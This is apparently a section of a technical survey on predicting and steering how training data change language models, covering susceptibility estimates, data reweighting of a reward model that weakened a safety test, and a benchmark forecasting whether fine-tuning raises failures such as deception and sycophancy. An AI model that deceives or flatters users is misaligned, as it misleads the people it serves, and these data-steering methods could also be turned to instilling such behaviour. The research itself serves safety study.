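The speed formula for a minimum is impractical for a large network because it requires the inverse of the Hessian $H$. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by averaging over many models close to the trained one. Each nearby model $x$ has weight proportional to $e^{-N L(x,s)}$, where the constant $N$ determines how strongly a high loss reduces the weight. Let $\phi(x)$ be any property of the model, such as its loss on refusals, and let $\langle\phi\rangle$ be its weighted average.

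If the share of source B rises by $\Delta s$, the loss of each model changes by $\Delta s\,(L_B - L_A)$. Its contribution to the average is therefore multiplied by

$$e^{-N\Delta s\,(L_B-L_A)} \approx 1 - N\Delta s\,(L_B-L_A).$$

Models that do relatively well on B now count for more. If those models also tend to have a high $\phi$, the average of $\phi$ rises. Working this out gives

$$\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle}{ds} = -N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\; L_B - L_A).$$

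Baker and colleagues divide this derivative by $N$ and call the result a susceptibility. To estimate it, they train the model further with added noise and a pull back towards its original weights, record $\phi$ and the losses, and calculate their covariance. They don't need to invert $H$, because the noise already moves the weights far in directions where the loss is flat and only a little where it is steep.

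The two methods agree in the one-weight model. At a share of 0.50, the curvature is 2, so with $N = 100$ the variance of the weight is about $1/(2\times100) = 0.005$. Since $L_B - L_A = -2x$, the covariance of $x$ with this difference is about $-0.01$. Multiplying by $-100$ gives a speed of about 1, which matches the speed formula. At 0.69, the curvature is about a tenth as large, so the variance and the speed are both about ten times as high. A rising susceptibility can therefore be a sign of critical slowing down.

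A pull of strength $\gamma$ towards the original weights in effect adds $\gamma/N$ to every curvature, so a strong pull can hide an approaching fold. The damping used with influence functions has the same drawback.

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a language model with only 3 million parameters. They measured how its attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, responded to shifts towards sources such as program code or legal text. The heads that continue repeated sequences showed a different pattern of responses from the others. This showed that the measurements reflect real structure in the model, but the experiment did not test whether they can predict a jump.

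### Choosing training data with susceptibilities

If susceptibilities show how data affect a model, a developer can also use them in reverse to find data that would produce a desired change. Wang and Murfet (2026) used this approach in *Patterning* to control the circuit that continues repeated sequences in a 3-million-parameter model. The circuit hardly formed when they removed the tokens most closely linked to it from the training loss, and it formed sooner when they gave those tokens two or four times their normal weight.

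Wang and Murfet's second experiment is closer to the problem of a jump between minima. They trained models to recognise correctly nested brackets, using examples that also fitted a simpler rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On strings where the two rules disagree, a model that has learned the nesting rule scores near 100% and one that has learned the counting rule scores near 0%. They used susceptibilities to choose extra examples that would favour one rule, although both rules classified every example the same way. They then trained 100 models on each dataset.

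| Training data | Average accuracy where the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| Original examples | 31.0% |
| With extra strings that are almost correctly nested | 0.4% |
| With extra strings that have almost equal counts | 49.7% |

Models trained on the original data split into two groups, with most following the counting rule. Adding the almost nested strings eliminated the nesting rule, as Wang and Murfet had expected, because those strings made it more complex for a network to represent. The almost equal strings also had the intended effect, but they did so by making the nesting rule simpler, not by making the counting rule more complex as planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a method that assumes tiny ones.

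In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. A reward model scores answers, and developers use these scores to train other models. This one tended to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. The researchers reweighted its 74,508 training pairs and trained it again. On pairs where the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds.

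The change had a large side effect on a safety-related test, which checks whether the reward model prefers a helpful answer to a worse one on sensitive prompts that a model should answer. When the better answer was also the longer or more formatted one, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, because the method had cut their average weight to 0.27. When they restored those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, so changing the weight of 2.8% of the training pairs moved this measure by about 31 points. The experiment compared only two settings, so the change in between could have been gradual. Still, a developer who looked only at overall accuracy, which was almost unchanged, would have missed the effect.

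The weights also worked on other models. They raised accuracy on the hard pairs by 16.0 points in a related model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points in one with 27 billion, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model. Reusing the weights avoids recomputing the susceptibilities for each model, which took about 2,000 hours on high-end chips the first time. As in the bracket experiment, the changes were too large for the linear theory to guarantee the result. The researchers used the theory as a guide to the direction of the change and chose its size by trial.

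None of these experiments used susceptibilities to predict a jump. A basic obstacle is that the method samples only models near the current one, so it gives no information about a distant minimum. In the one-weight model, the speed at a share of 0.50 is 1, so the local derivative predicts that raising the share to 0.70 will move the safe minimum from −1 to −0.8. But at 0.70 the safe minimum no longer exists, and the weight ends up at 1.16.

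An average over both valleys would contain that information. With $N = 100$ and a share of 0.50, each valley would contribute half of the average, and the derivative of the average would be about 200 instead of 1. But noisy training rarely crosses from one valley to the other, and Baker and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible to sample the whole space of weights. In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet could compare the two solutions because they already had trained models of each kind. A developer with only safe models does not know where to look for the unsafe minimum.

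### Forecasts from the training data

A developer might instead try to predict the outcome by reading the data before training. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make one kind of failure more common. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

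The final test used only the five most capable models and nine of the datasets, all of which had been held back until then, so every test case combined a new model with new data. The failure became more common in 95 of the 426 cases.

| Forecasting method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model predicts its own failures | 0.448 |
| Leading models asked directly | 0.48–0.653 |
| Open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 |
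| Leading models also shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| Combined method | 0.801 |

In the combined method, one language model searches the dataset for harmful patterns and writes a report. Another rates how coherently the data push towards each failure. A simple regression combines these ratings with how common each failure usually is and how often the target model shows it before training. Reading the data improved the predictions, since the AUROC fell to 0.736 without the ratings.

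Forecasts of this quality could help a developer decide which datasets to examine first, but they are not accurate enough to replace testing. On a balanced set of cases, the combined method was right 69.7% of the time. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.134, compared with 0.173 for always forecasting the overall failure rate of 22%. The outcomes came from multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to filter real training data, the resulting models usually did better on those questions but showed no clear benefit in a test with open-ended conversations.

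Chen and colleagues' benchmark includes a small test in which sycophantic examples made up 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the training data, with ordinary conversations making up the rest. Forecasts were about equally accurate at every share, as measured by the Brier score; AUROC is not reported for each share. Failures became only slightly more common as the share rose, so the results provide little evidence about whether forecasts can detect a jump. Each of the three mixtures also supplied at most 64 questions, because there were at most four test models and 16 kinds of failure.

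The combined method may not be well suited to finding a critical share. The language model that rates the data also estimates the dose, meaning how much of the harmful pattern the data contain, but the regression omits that estimate. The outcome is a yes-or-no label, so its cut-off could make a gradual change look sudden. A better test would ask forecasters to predict the failure rate at closely spaced shares, using datasets for which repeated training runs have already shown where that rate rises.
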